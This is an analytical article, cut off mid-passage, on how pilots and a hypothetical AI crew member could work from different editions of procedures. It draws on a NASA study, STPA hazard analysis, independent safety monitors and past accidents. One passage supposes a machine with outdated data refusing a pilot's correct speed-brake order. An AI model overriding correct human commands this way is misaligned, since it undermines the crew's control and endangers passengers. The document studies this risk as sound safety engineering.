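# When pilots and an AI crew member are trained and updated separately: mismatched knowledge in the cockpit and how to analyse it

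## How pilots and machines are trained and kept up to date

Most airliners fly with two pilots. The pilot flying controls the aircraft, while the pilot monitoring watches the instruments, talks to air traffic control and assists. NASA and other bodies have funded research on giving one of these jobs to an AI crew member, a machine that takes over tasks from a human pilot and shares decisions with the remaining one. The pilot and the machine would be trained differently and have separate update channels. When a procedure, a map or the aircraft changed, the pilot would get a training course or a bulletin, and the machine would get a new database or a retrained model.

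Suppose an airline changes its procedure so that crews lower the landing gear at 1,800 feet on the approach instead of 2,500, which saves fuel. Engineers update the AI crew member overnight, but the pilot has just come back from leave and has not read the bulletin. At 2,500 feet the pilot expects the wheels to come down, and nothing happens. Although the pilot is correctly following the old procedure and the AI the new one, the pilot may suspect a fault or reach for the lever at a busy point in the flight.

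This is a version mismatch, in which the pilot and the machine work from different editions of a procedure, map, rule or system description. The altitudes above are invented, but the situation comes from *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a study that Honeywell and SRI International wrote for NASA. The study describes a pilot who has not been briefed on changes already loaded into the machine, and also a pilot who is more current than the machine. Some revisions only save the airline money, while others carry safety changes that the regulator has ordered, so the consequences of being a month behind vary a great deal.

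### How pilots renew their knowledge

An airline pilot needs a type rating, a qualification for one type of aircraft, as well as a licence. Pilots earn it through ground school, simulator sessions and a test. Under European rules, a type rating for an airliner lasts one year, and the pilot extends it by passing a proficiency check, normally in a simulator. The airline must also run its own proficiency check every six months and, every twelve, a line check, in which a qualified captain observes an ordinary flight. Under the standard US rules, captains must pass a proficiency check every twelve months and complete either a check or an approved simulator course every six. The intervals are twice as long for co-pilots. Many US airlines instead follow their own cycle under an alternative programme approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

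Six months is too long to wait for most changes, so pilots learn about them from documents. The manufacturer revises its operations manual, and the airline rewrites its standard operating procedures to match. Bulletins cover whatever cannot wait for the next revision. Notices to pilots report problems such as a closed runway or a failed radio beacon, and crews review them before each flight. A pilot who moves to a new variant of a familiar aircraft takes a further course. European rules distinguish differences training, which includes practice on a training device or the aircraft, from familiarisation, which requires only additional knowledge.

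The channels leave very different evidence of what a pilot has learned. In a simulator an examiner sees what the pilot does, but after a bulletin the airline may have only a record that the pilot opened it. Alves and colleagues point out that much of what pilots know is tacit, built up by experience rather than by reading. A pilot with a ten-year habit may therefore revert to the old procedure under pressure, even after reading the current manual.

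### How knowledge reaches a machine

The automation in today's airliners changes when staff load new software or databases. The navigation database, which holds the runways, beacons, waypoints and routes that the flight management computer uses, is updated most regularly. Under an international schedule, countries bring planned changes to this information into force on common dates 28 days apart. Suppliers build a new database for each date, and airline staff load it into the aircraft. The pilots' charts follow the same schedule but are supplied separately. Software updates and changes to an airline's procedures have no such schedule.

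An AI crew member would need to know much more than where the runways are. Alves and colleagues see three ways of giving it that knowledge:

- **Explicit requirements.** Engineers write detailed rules for every phase and procedure of a flight and program them, as they do for conventional avionics.
- **Machine learning.** The system trains on the recorded behaviour of human pilots.
- **Model-based synthesis.** Engineers build a model of a complete flight, and the machine plans its behaviour from that model while flying.

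Each of these methods would need a different kind of update. With explicit rules, an engineer can change the line that states the gear altitude. A trained network must be retrained on examples of the new procedure, and there may be no recordings of pilots flying it on the day it takes effect. In the synthesis approach, an engineer edits the flight model, which changes the behaviour wherever the planner uses the edited part, perhaps in situations nobody considered. Alves and colleagues expected the first two methods, especially machine learning, to be brittle in unforeseen circumstances. They noted that systems that learn emergency procedures learn only the ones they have seen. Their list of methods predates language models that can consult the text of a manual directly.

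A machine could also keep learning in service, but this would be difficult to approve. When software in the field changes, engineers usually have to validate the whole modified system, and Alves and colleagues judged it infeasible, with the methods of 2018, to repeat this after every small step of learning. Developers can avoid the problem by freezing the model and replacing it in batches. Each batch then has a version number that the pilot can look up, which a continuously learning machine would not have.

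Alves and colleagues propose testing both the pilot and the AI crew member on version checks. They warn that separate channels can leave pilot and machine with inconsistent information, but their sample test would not detect this. In it, the pilot opens one page of the flight management system to confirm the software version and another to confirm the navigation database, while the AI crew member runs automatic software checks at start-up. Both checks compare what is in the machine with the latest issue, not with what the pilot last read.

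### Sound reasoning from a wrong picture

An old edition is dangerous because it can weaken a pilot's situational awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The definition comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, and *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) sets out its three levels. For example, a pilot reads that the airspeed is low (perception), realises that the automatic throttle is not maintaining speed (comprehension) and foresees a stall (projection). The second and third levels depend on a mental model, a person's working idea of how a system behaves and what state it is in. A pilot with an outdated model can read every instrument correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

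Such a model can survive much contrary evidence. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the pilot fits each new event into the existing model until one doesn't fit. The model then collapses, and the pilot has to rebuild it in whatever time is left. Selective attention makes this problem worse. Baxter, Besnard and Riley point out in *Cognitive Mismatches in the Cockpit* that a modern cockpit has too many variables for anyone to check them all, so pilots learn which few usually predict the state of the aircraft and watch those. This suggests that a software change could make different variables the important ones to watch without changing any display.

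Baxter and colleagues use the term "cognitive mismatch" for a difference between a pilot's mental model and how the system really works. Their example is the accident at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994, involving an Airbus A300-600 with conventional automation and no AI. About 100 seconds before impact, the crew mistakenly engaged the go-around mode, which applies full thrust and climbs, as after an abandoned landing. The captain noticed within five seconds and called for the crew to disengage it, but the mode stayed on. The first officer tried to force the nose down instead. The autopilot, which came on 13 seconds after the go-around mode, took over the horizontal stabiliser, and the nose later rose again. The aircraft stalled at 52 degrees nose-up, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

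Baxter and colleagues concede that an intelligent assistant that only flagged the error would not have saved the flight, because the captain had already found it. Telling pilots that something is wrong does not tell them how to fix it, which is a useful caution for the design of AI crew members, though this case involved a much simpler machine.

Machines, like pilots, depend on an internal picture of what they control. The general term for this picture, whether a person or a machine holds it, is a process model. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012), which set out much of modern system safety, starts with the example of a thermostat, whose process model contains little more than the current and desired temperatures. A pilot's process model is much larger but holds the same kinds of content: how the variables relate, what their values are now, and how the process can change from one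 state to another.

The automatic brakes of an airliner show the whole loop. They are a running example in the *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and Thomas (2018), a guide to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). STPA is a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control actions and their causes, including cases where no part has failed. The loop runs as follows:

1. Sensors send feedback to the brake controller, for instance whether there is weight on the wheels and where the throttle levers stand.
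2. From this feedback the controller updates its process model, which records whether the aircraft has landed or the crew has rejected a take-off.
3. A control algorithm selects a command that suits the model. If the aircraft has landed and the system is armed, the command is to brake.
4. The brakes act on the wheels, and the sensors report the result.

If the process model registers a landing while the aircraft is accelerating for a normal take-off, the algorithm applies the brakes, exactly as its designers specified. This command is an unsafe control action, one that leads to a hazard because it is missing, wrong, mistimed, or applied for too long or too short a time. It can occur even though every component of the controller might be working. Leveson recounts a similar case in space flight, in which the Mars Polar Lander's software registered a landing too early and shut down the descent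 engines. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) diagrams a similar spacecraft case as a control loop and stresses that the software worked as designed.

Leveson and Thomas give four reasons why a process model becomes wrong. The controller receives incorrect information, misinterprets or ignores correct information, receives information late or never, or needs information that does not exist. The third reason applies to the pilot back from leave, who has not received the information. The fourth applies if no display shows which edition the machine is using.

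They treat the control algorithm separately, and one flaw they list is an algorithm that becomes inadequate as things change. A person's control algorithm is their decision-making, which training and procedures shape. The distinction matters for version mismatch. An old map corrupts the process model, but sensors may expose the error by showing that the aircraft is not where the map puts it. An old procedure is part of the algorithm, and no sensor on the aircraft can detect that the airline has changed it.

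### Designers and operators

Besides the mismatch between crew members, Leveson describes one between a system's designers and its operators. Designers form their model before the system exists, from ideals and averages. They may assume one closing time for a valve, for example, though real valves vary. The operators' training and procedures come from this model. Operators also learn from experience with the system as built, which keeps changing through wear, repair and modification. Training always lags behind these changes.

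Operators close part of the gap by trying things, seeing how the system responds and adjusting their mental model of it. Leveson regards this as the reason human operators are so valuable. But to find out where the limits of safe behaviour now lie, people must occasionally cross them. Pilots can do little of that with passengers aboard, so they have to rely more on manuals and simulators.

Parts of one system can also change at different speeds, which Leveson calls asynchronous evolution. Her example, which involved no AI, is the accidental shooting down of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters by two US Air Force F-15 fighters over northern Iraq in 1994. The fighters had been upgraded with jam-resistant radios, which were better on their own but could not communicate with the older sets in the helicopters. The fighters also carried an older radio technology that would have worked, but nobody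 had told the pilots to use it with Army helicopters.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies these ideas to AI and recommends that designers, operators and other affected people periodically realign their mental models. The chapter argues from principles and past accidents and does not test this recommendation. Machine learning may well make realignment harder, because retraining can change a system's behaviour in ways its designers have yet to describe, and until they do, nobody can document the change correctly in the manual.

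### Three kinds of disconnect

The usual names for differences between crew members come from *The breakdown of coordinated decision making in distributed systems* (Bearman, Paletz and colleagues, 2010). In an informational disconnect, two crew members hold different information, as when only the machine has the new gear procedure. In an evaluative disconnect, they hold the same information but judge it differently, as when both see the same gap between two storms on the radar and only one considers it wide enough. In an operational disconnect, one crew member's actions or plans differ from what the other expects, as when one leaves the wheels up at 2,500 feet and the other expects them down. Alves and colleagues suppose that informational and evaluative disconnects often lead to operational ones. If so, a crew would tend to notice the difference in action first and have to work back to the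 cause.

Bearman and colleagues drew their categories of disconnect from incident reports in the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, then repeated the analysis on transcripts from the Apollo 13 mission. Evaluative disconnects were significantly harder to resolve than the others. Alves and colleagues cite this finding to argue that mixed crews should be designed to have a shared understanding of information. They describe the reports as coming from two-pilot operations, but the breakdowns that Bearman's team studied in them were between pilots and air traffic controllers, who work in different places and do different jobs. It is unclear whether two crew members side by side would show the same pattern.

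There is evidence that the pattern does not hold everywhere. In *Breakdowns in coordinated decision making at and above the incident management team*, Bearman, Grunwald and colleagues (2015) applied the same categories to official inquiries into three Australian wildfires and found 44 breakdowns containing 83 disconnects. This time the teams nearly always resolved the evaluative disconnects but rarely resolved the informational and operational ones effectively. One possible reason is that people who judge the same facts differently tend to find out as soon as they talk, whereas people who lack a fact do not know to ask for it. If so, a version mismatch would be among the disconnects that are hard to resolve.

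Giving everyone the same data only partly solves the problem of mismatched knowledge. Bearman, Miller and Orasanu (2011), in *Pilot/Controller Coordinated Decision Making in the Next Generation Air Transportation System*, asked focus groups of human-factors specialists, students and a technical expert about five planned air traffic technologies. The groups concluded that a common source does not guarantee that pilots and controllers look at the same information, or that they decide better when they do. They also expected that overconfidence in automation could keep people from raising disagreements they should raise. These are expert forecasts and are not based on measured behaviour.

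### Crew resource management

Airlines already use crew resource management to find and repair such differences between people. Pilots learn to share information, divide tasks, say aloud what they intend, cross-check each other's settings and speak up when something looks wrong. The practice grew out of accidents such as that of United Airlines flight 173, which ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, in 1978 while its crew worked on a landing gear problem. The training is now mandatory.

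Alves and colleagues consider second opinions an essential reason, possibly the only one, for having two pilots. The pilot monitoring usually agrees at once because a standard procedure applies, but in an abnormal situation the two may need to confer. *Safety Listening in High-Risk Situations*, a 2025 analysis of how crews respond when someone voices a concern, includes an exchange from LOT Polish Airlines flight 5055, which lost an engine to an explosion in 1987. One crew member asked whether there was a fire, another thought there probably was, and within moments the crew had identified the engine and called for its shutdown. The question corrected the whole crew's understanding of the problem, but the fire still destroyed the flight controls and the aircraft crashed.

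The check can fail in at least two ways. One pilot may persist in a wrong assessment while colleagues try to correct it, and Alves and colleagues cite the 1978 crash of Air India flight 855 as an example. Both pilots may also make the same mistake. Pilots at one airline learn from the same manuals and bulletins, so an error in a bulletin can mislead them both, and neither will object. An AI crew member with its own update channel might catch that error. But because it is updated separately, it will also sometimes object when the pilot is right and its own data are out of date, and the two then need a way to establish which edition is current.

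Human colleagues usually manage mismatched knowledge by asking questions and noticing when the other person looks puzzled. Alves and colleagues found in 2018 that almost no research had tried to give machines a comparable awareness of their human partners. Cockpit alerts followed fixed schemes designed for a pilot who was always vigilant and knew the logic of every mode.

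## The 2018 NASA study that identified the problem

NASA commissioned the study by Alves and colleagues under its Assurance Reasoning for Increasingly Autonomous Systems (ARIAS) project, which called an AI crew member an "increasingly autonomous (IA) system". The team had to work out how safety requirements, engineers' arguments that an aircraft is safe, the design of its systems and the tests would change if an IA system replaced one of the two pilots. They had no such system to examine, so they worked from tasks that pilots described, incident reports and published research on machine learning.

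Only a few of the study's roughly 160 pages deal with version mismatch, and the relevant passages are spread across the chapters on crew resource management, certification, requirements and hazard analysis. Together, they form an argument about how changes get from the people who decide on them to the cockpit, and what happens when a change reaches only the pilot or only the machine.

### The updates that safety assessment leaves out

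Engineers certify aircraft software by following prescribed development processes and checking the code against its requirements. People keep revising manuals, procedures and software for as long as the fleet flies. The FAA also issues advisory circulars, which give guidance, and airworthiness directives, which order a repair or inspection. Alves and colleagues point out that safety assessments cover this work only implicitly. In effect, assessors assume that each change arrives where it should.

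The assumption has been reasonable while people have distributed the information. Someone in a training department can notice that a bulletin contradicts the manual and ring the fleet office to ask which applies. An AI crew member would share responsibility for putting changes into practice, and to do so it would need upgrades of its own, delivered separately from the pilots' updates. Partly for this reason, the team want analysts to model these processes explicitly, as a flow of information through a series of steps, and to ask how each step affects safety.

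Such a model of the invented change in gear altitude, from 2,500 to 1,800 feet, might begin when the airline's operations department approves the new altitude and sends it to a technical writer and an engineer. The writer turns it into a bulletin, which each pilot may or may not read before the next duty. Meanwhile, the engineer turns it into a changed rule or a set of training examples, a test team checks the new release, and mechanics load it into the aircraft one by one. An analyst can ask how long each step takes, how it can fail and who learns that it is complete. In this process, nobody learns whether the change has reached both a given pilot and the aircraft that pilot is about to fly.

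The study's own list of requirements falls a little short of this advice. The team distinguish information that the machine must "obtain", because it changes before or during a flight, from information that it must "have knowledge of", because it sits in stored memory and supports all flights. Weather, notices to pilots and the latest flight management database are in the first group, while standard operating, emergency and navigation procedures are in the second. Elsewhere the team ask that the machine carry current versions of its reference material, so this may be just loose wording. But an engineer who built to the list might load the procedures once and never update them, even though bulletins change them. Other entries require the machine to check the pilot's actions against standard procedures and to query unexpected ones, but none requires a record of which edition the pilot has learned.

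### A hazard analysis of the landing gear

The team tried out STPA on a crew of one pilot and one machine by applying it to a single task, lowering the landing gear. In a two-pilot crew, the pilot monitoring normally lowers the gear after checking the state of the aircraft, the landing clearance and the instructions of the pilot flying. The analysis follows the four stages in Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), though with an older numbering. The stages are defining losses and hazards, drawing the control structure, finding the unsafe control actions and explaining how each could occur.

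A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Alves and colleagues counted delays, annoyance and reduced safety margins as losses, as well as crashes, and rated the severity of each. One hazard can lead to several losses. If the gear is still up just before touchdown and the pilots are unaware of it, the aircraft may crash or catch fire. If they notice, they go around, and the airline loses time and money. The broad list of losses suits the study of version mismatch because confusion over the gear would probably end in a go-around far more often than in a crash, and an analysis limited to crashes could miss it.

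The team's hazard, "Landing gear not deployed before touch down", would not meet the handbook's criteria. Leveson and Thomas want hazards that describe the whole aircraft and name no component, because an analyst who starts from a component easily overlooks other causes. They would presumably treat a retracted gear as one cause of a broader hazard, such as the loss of the airframe's integrity. Naming the landing gear in the hazard does little harm in a demonstration on one task.

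The control structure is a diagram in which commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. It shows functions rather than wiring, and an arrow does not mean that the lower box always obeys. The team drew an operational diagram, in which the pilot and the machine deal with sensors, actuators and the process they control, and a management diagram, which adds bodies such as the airline and its training organisation. Leveson and Thomas count an airline's standard procedures as a form of control. On that reading, a bulletin is a command from the airline to the pilot, and a proficiency check is part of the feedback. For the machine, the command would be a database load and the feedback a version number.

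Alves and colleagues drew separate connections for the pilot and the machine, and coloured red those that the machine added. Many of the commands and reports look the same for both, such as lowering the gear or receiving a new procedure, but the team separated them because the same content would travel by different means. A pilot operates the gear by hand, while the machine sends a message over a network. Their training differs too. The team concluded from these separate connections that regulatory and procedural updates could also reach pilot and machine by completely different means. The information could then become inconsistent, which would give the two different situational awareness and different strategies for handling the flight, and might cause an accident.

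A simpler diagram would have hidden this. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to begin with broad boxes, such as one flight crew of two or three pilots, and to add detail later. This grouping works well for pilots who attend the same courses and read the same bulletins. But if the box also contains a machine, a single arrow carries new procedures to the whole crew, and the analyst cannot show an update that reached only the pilot. Separate boxes let the analyst show that update and check whether any arrow between pilot and machine carries information about which edition each is using.

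It is hard to judge how much STPA contributed to the discovery. The team drew their diagrams using a task analysis and requirements from an earlier phase of the project. The study's requirements chapter already calls for a machine that can spot when a pilot is working from a different version of a reference, so the analysts may well have had the problem in mind before they drew the diagram.

### From unsafe commands to their causes

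Next, the analyst asks when each command would lead to a hazard. This can happen in four ways, a list that Leveson and Thomas call provably complete. The examples below show how each might apply to the machine's command to lower the gear. All are illustrations except the missing command, which comes from the study.

- The command is missing: the machine does not lower the gear before the aircraft touches down.
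- The command itself causes a hazard: the machine lowers the gear at a speed high enough to damage it.
- The timing or order is wrong: the machine lowers the gear so late that it is still moving at touchdown.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long: this can happen only if the machine has to hold the command, for example until the gear locks.

Each entry has to state the actual circumstances that make the command unsafe, regardless of what the controller believes. Under this rule, using an outdated procedure belongs among the causes in the last stage, not among the unsafe control actions.

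For that stage, Alves and colleagues chose the entry "IA does not command landing gear deployment until aircraft touch down" and arranged its causes as a tree. They used SAHRA, a tool from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences that displays STPA results as mind maps. The branch they explain starts with the machine's training, which taught it to lower the gear only when certain conditions hold, such as the right aircraft mode and certain sensor readings. The next level is a sensor failure that makes those conditions appear unmet. The level below that has two causes, inadequate testing of the sensors' reliability and training that did not prepare the machine for such a failure. Replacing a sensor would therefore fix one aircraft but leave the gap in the training.

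The same root can have a branch for version mismatch, because the machine learned its conditions from a particular edition of the procedure. Suppose the airline has changed the conditions and briefed its pilots, but the machine's retraining is scheduled for next month. Until then, the machine waits for a cue that the new procedure no longer produces, while the pilot assumes that the machine has the same instructions. Leveson and Thomas list this kind of outdated control algorithm among their causes. They also insist that if a scenario depends on information that never arrived, the analyst must explain why it didn't.

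The method works less well for the example of the pilot back from leave. Lowering the wheels is safe at either 1,800 or 2,500 feet, so an analyst who checks the machine's commands one at a time will find nothing wrong. The danger comes from what the pilot does when he or she sees that the wheels aren't down at 2,500 feet, and an analyst will find it only by considering the two crew members together.

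Alves and colleagues recognised this kind of limit. They wrote that analysts had so far applied STPA only to systems with an intelligent human controller and a much less intelligent automatic one. In a mixed crew both would be intelligent, and the machine's model of the flight might differ greatly from the pilot's. In their example, a pilot starts to suspect a failed sensor and works the gear by hand. They argued that the machine should try to understand this action, or at least question it, before sending an opposing command. They called for an extended form of STPA for such crews, combined with simulation, because analysts might never be able to list every troublesome interaction.

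The 2018 NASA study describes its analysis as a demonstration, "neither exhaustive nor an exact representation" of a real STPA. It specifies the machine's connections in less detail than the pilot's, because the machine was still only a concept, and notes that the results depend on the analyst's skill and judgement. It includes no flight test, and no simulator trial in which a pilot and a machine work from different versions. The study makes a good case that version mismatch could arise and shows how, but other evidence is needed to establish how often it would happen and how pilots would react.

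### Who should give way

Either the pilot or the machine can be out of date, and Alves and colleagues expect different things in each case. If the pilot is more current, the machine may question a command or do something that used to be standard. Alves and colleagues expect the pilot to understand why they disagree and override the machine. That seems fair for a pilot with years on the type, but one who qualified last month may have learned only the new procedure and would not recognise the old one.

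If the machine's information is more current, it would first have to detect from the pilot's inputs or actions that the pilot is using an older manual. The team ask whether it should then defer to the pilot and revert to the older version, but they don't answer the question. They add that for a safety-related change, the machine may need to tell the pilot the new instructions. The pilot would then have to trust that the machine is correct and has the latest data.

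The answer depends partly on why the procedure changed. If the new gear altitude only saves fuel, the machine can defer and lower the wheels at 2,500 feet, and the airline loses a little money. If the regulator ordered a change after an accident, deferring would bring the old danger back. Even harmless deferring would require extra engineering. The machine would have to carry both the old and current editions, and engineers would have to show that it behaves safely under each and while switching between them in flight.

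When a pilot does something that the machine's edition does not prescribe, the machine has much the same evidence whatever the reason. The pilot may be a month behind or ahead, may have made a slip, or may be deviating on purpose, as the flight rules allow in an emergency. A machine with old data could therefore "correct" a pilot who is right.

The team's sample requirements for speed brakes show how this might happen. Speed brakes help an aircraft that is too high or too fast to lose energy. If the pilot flying orders them extended when the conditions for using them are not met, the machine must leave them in and explain why. The requirement does not state the conditions, which have to come from the procedures. A machine using last month's conditions could therefore meet the requirement exactly and still refuse a correct order. According to the team, whether the pilot can insist depends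 on how much authority the designers have given the machine.

*Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, a set of slides by Rushby, one of the study's authors, proposes giving the machine a model of the pilot's beliefs. The machine would run a fault diagnosis on this model, much as it might on an engine, to find an explanation that gets through to a pilot who is fixed on a wrong idea. Rushby adds that the human is sometimes right and the machine then has to take advice, citing Qantas flight 32 in 2010, which had conventional automation and no AI. Version mismatch complicates this diagnosis because the fault may lie in the edition the machine uses as its standard.

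Alves and colleagues argue that any situation can have only one ultimate authority, and that designers must choose it in advance. Otherwise somebody would first need the authority to decide what the situation is. They conclude that an aircraft designed to protect itself from a malicious crew cannot also let the crew override certain failures of the machine, and they allow no exceptions. By the same logic, a machine that can enforce a new safety rule over the crew's objections will also enforce its own rule when that rule is outdated.

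It would be better to resolve a mismatch in knowledge before take-off, and another of the study's examples suggests how. While the pilot is away from the flight deck, air traffic control asks for a change of altitude. The pilot returns, sees the aircraft climbing and asks for control to go back to the earlier altitude. The machine should withhold control until it has briefed the pilot and the two have agreed on the next steps. With access to the pilot's training record, a machine could give a similar briefing at the gate, listing the procedures that have changed since the pilot last flew. There would also be time to ask whether the pilot has understood them.

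### How often the two would differ

To illustrate the scale with invented numbers, suppose an airline makes 12 changes a year that concern both pilot and machine, and one of them receives each change an average of 20 days before the other. The average number of open mismatches is the rate of changes multiplied by the average lag, or 12 × 20 ÷ 365 = 0.66.

If the changes arrive at random and independently of each other, the number open at any moment follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events. The chance that none is open is e^(−0.66), or about 52%, so the chance that at least one is open is about 48%. Other release patterns give different results.

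| How the 12 changes arrive | Lag | Average number open | Share of time with at least one open |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 days on average | 0.66 | 48% |
| Evenly spaced through the year | exactly 20 days | 0.66 | 66% |
| All on one day of the year | exactly 20 days | 0.66 | 5% |
| At random | 5 days on average | 0.16 | 15% |

Most open mismatches would have no effect on a given flight, since the crew may never need the procedure. Even so, with lags this long, an airline could not treat mismatches as rare. Releasing all the changes together leaves the average unchanged but confines the mismatches to 20 days, when the airline could brief its crews with special care. This would be hard to do with safety changes, because some would then wait for months. Shortening the lag helps however the changes are released, and an airline can do so by briefing pilots sooner or by delaying the machine's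 update until they have caught up.

### Checks on what each crew member knows

Alves and colleagues propose testing the machine in simulated normal and abnormal conditions, much as an examiner tests a pilot. Pilots might take a knowledge test after training, after a system update or at a periodic review, and the machine would take a comparable one. The sample tasks cover software and database versions, operating modes, sensor faults, and heading and position data. In the task on modes, the pilot describes how they differ, while the machine checks that the automatically selected mode matches the display.

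The tasks are paired by topic, but each crew member has to meet its own standard. As with the version check, both could pass despite having learned different procedures. To find a mismatch, an examiner would have to ask both the same operational question, such as the altitude for lowering the gear, and compare their answers with each other.

The version check could even create a mismatch. One listed criterion is that the machine successfully performs software updates at start-up. If an update contained a new procedure, the machine would switch to it minutes before departure, after the pilot had prepared for the flight. The airline would need a rule that no such update takes effect until somebody has told the pilot.

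Timing also limits periodic checks. On the invented figures above, a test every six months would fall within only about one in nine of the mismatches that last 20 days. A paired check would catch far more if the airline ran it whenever a change took effect, though that could mean a dozen short tests a year for every pilot. The team regard knowledge checks as a way to assess individual competence. To study how pilot and machine interact, they recommend modelling and simulating the whole crew.

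### Registered disagreement

The team also want the pilot to be able to register a disagreement with the machine explicitly, as well as override it, so that engineers can later analyse the disagreement and improve the system.

A record of pilots' objections could help find version mismatches across a fleet. An engineer could reasonably suspect an old database if forty pilots object to the same action in the week after a procedure changes, whereas if only one pilot objects to an action the others accept, the airline might check that pilot's bulletins first. To tell these cases apart, the record would need to include the edition loaded in the machine and the latest edition the pilot had studied.

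The remedy works only after the flight, and only for differences that the pilot notices. The proposal lets the pilot record disagreement with the machine, but it doesn't describe a log of pilot actions that the machine flags. Such a log would help to find pilots whose knowledge is out of date, though pilots might well see it as surveillance.

### An independent monitor

The most ambitious proposal is a separate system that monitors the whole aircraft, including the pilot and the machine, and compares its state with a model of "safe flight". Alves and colleagues thought monitoring was the only feasible way to assure the machine's integrated tasks, though they wanted conventional verification as well. Rushby explains that testing alone cannot provide this assurance. All the aircraft of one type may fly about a billion hours over their lifetime, and engineers can test for perhaps 100,000. After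 100,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 100,000 without one is only about 50%. A learned system also has no explicit requirements to check, only training data. After retraining, hours flown with the old network are weaker evidence about the new one.

A monitor can be much simpler than the system it watches, because checking a flight is easier than flying it. For example, the machine might need complex logic to decide when to retract the landing gear, while the monitor might need only a rule that the gear should be up above 5,000 feet over the ground or above 250 knots, except in emergencies. The team suggest a generic model for all aircraft, which international bodies or safety authorities could manage and certify, and a separate model for each aircraft type. They would derive the rules from sources such as the FAA's handbooks.

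Such a monitor would not detect the disagreement at 2,500 feet. Its rule concerns much higher altitudes and speeds, so it would not react to the gear being up or down. It would react only if the ensuing confusion led to an unsafe state. The team designed it this way because they do not want it to second-guess the machine's choices. The monitor therefore limits the damage from a version mismatch but does not remove the mismatch.

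The team estimate how good the monitor would have to be with a short formula:

risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (F × M) + c₂ × A

F is the probability that the aircraft, including its pilot and its machine, gets into an unsafe condition, M is the probability that the monitor misses it, and A is the probability of a false alarm. The losses from a missed danger and a false alarm are c₁ and c₂. Because a missed danger may be catastrophic, F × M has to be around one in a billion per hour, which current aircraft achieve. The team suggest an M of at most 0.1, a number they say is arbitrary. An M of 0.1 would let F rise to about one in 100 million per hour, ten times the current level. They think M can be kept this low if engineers are at least 90% confident that the monitor is perfect.

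False alarms need a limit too, because pilots who hear too many will ignore the real ones. A limit of one false alarm a year per aircraft corresponds to roughly A = 0.0001 per hour. The team call the combination of limits on missed dangers and false alarms demanding. Making the monitor more cautious is an easy way to miss fewer dangers, but it also causes more false alarms.

### Whether the monitor needs updating

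The monitor needs its own update channel because its rules come from handbooks and regulations, which change. Rushby lists updates "following any incidents" as part of the plan, and Alves and colleagues want to use recorded disagreements to improve both the safe-flight model and the machine. There would then be three versions of the rules in the cockpit: the pilot's, the machine's and the monitor's.

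An outdated monitor could fail in two ways. If it lacks a new safety rule, it will stay silent when the crew break that rule. If a new procedure permits something the old rules forbid, it will raise a false alarm when the crew follow that procedure. If this happened once per flight on an aircraft that makes four flights a day, a 20-day delay in the update would produce 80 false alarms, against an allowance of one a year. The team's rules make this worse, because the machine must respond to an alarm by acting promptly to correct the situation, and only the pilot may override. A machine with the current procedure would therefore have to abandon it because of an outdated monitor, unless the pilot stepped in.

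Outdated rules can also invalidate the calculation. Multiplying F by M is valid only if the monitor fails independently of everything it watches, so the team ask for a different design and physically separate equipment. Neither helps if the monitor and the machine both rely on the same superseded handbook, because they would then share the error and the monitor would miss it every time instead of one time in ten.

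Coarse rules offer some protection, since a limit of 5,000 feet can stay valid through many revisions of an airline's procedures. The monitor would probably need far fewer updates than the machine, but those updates would tend to concern safety, where delay is most dangerous. Alves and colleagues say it is a daunting challenge to design a monitor that can handle every critical situation yet is simple enough to verify. They advise starting with a small monitor and a few achievable rules. Rushby speculates that an aircraft could use several small, independent monitors, perhaps with separate ones for matters such as cruise, approach and landing gear. Engineers could then revise the landing-gear rules without changing the others, but they would have to track the version of every monitor on board.

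## Mount Erebus and Cali: when the crew's papers and the navigation computer disagreed

The 2018 NASA study described a hypothetical pilot and machine with different information. Airline crews had already flown with navigation computers whose stored route differed from the one the pilots had in mind, and official investigators reconstructed two of these flights in detail. Neither aircraft carried AI, and both computers accurately followed their stored coordinates, so any lesson for an AI crew member is an analogy.

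The first flight was a sightseeing trip from Auckland over Antarctica. On 28 November 1979, Air New Zealand flight 901, a McDonnell Douglas DC-10, flew into the lower slopes of Mount Erebus, a 12,450-foot volcano on Ross Island. All 257 people on board died.

### The route the crew studied

The flight was due to turn for home at McMurdo Station, a US base on Ross Island. A straight line from Cape Hallett, the previous waypoint, to the base passes almost directly over Mount Erebus. Military aircraft instead flew down McMurdo Sound, a stretch of flat sea ice up to 40 miles wide to the west of the island, and turned left at its end.

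The longitude of one waypoint determined which of these routes the computer would follow. In 1977 Air New Zealand's flight plans led to the base, first to its airfield (166°48′ east) and later to a nearby radio beacon (166°41′). In 1978 the airline moved its flight plans to a ground computer. The chief navigator, by his own account, typed 164°48′ instead of 166°48′ and missed the error when he checked the screen. A degree of longitude that far south spans about 12.6 nautical miles (60 × cos 77.9°), so the two-degree error moved the waypoint about 25 miles west and put the route over the Sound.

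Peter Mahon, the judge who conducted the public inquiry alone, doubted this account. In the New Zealand Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission to Inquire into the Crash* (1981), he thought the navigators had probably moved the waypoint deliberately to keep aircraft clear of high ground, though he made no positive finding. Whether or not the move was deliberate, the airline's flight plans routed aircraft down the Sound for 14 months.

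Captain Collins and First Officer Cassin attended their briefing on 9 November, 19 days before the flight. *Aircraft Accident Report No. 79-139*, by the chief inspector of air accidents (Chippendale, 1980), lists the briefing materials, which conflicted. The recorded commentary described a direct route, with "Mt Erebus, almost 13000 feet, ahead" and the base 20 miles beyond. But two charts and a slide showed a track down the Sound, and the sample flight plan had the western longitude. A photograph that supposedly showed the approach to the mountain was taken from the wrong side and showed Erebus to the left of the aircraft's path. Nobody gave the crew a topographical map with the route drawn on it.

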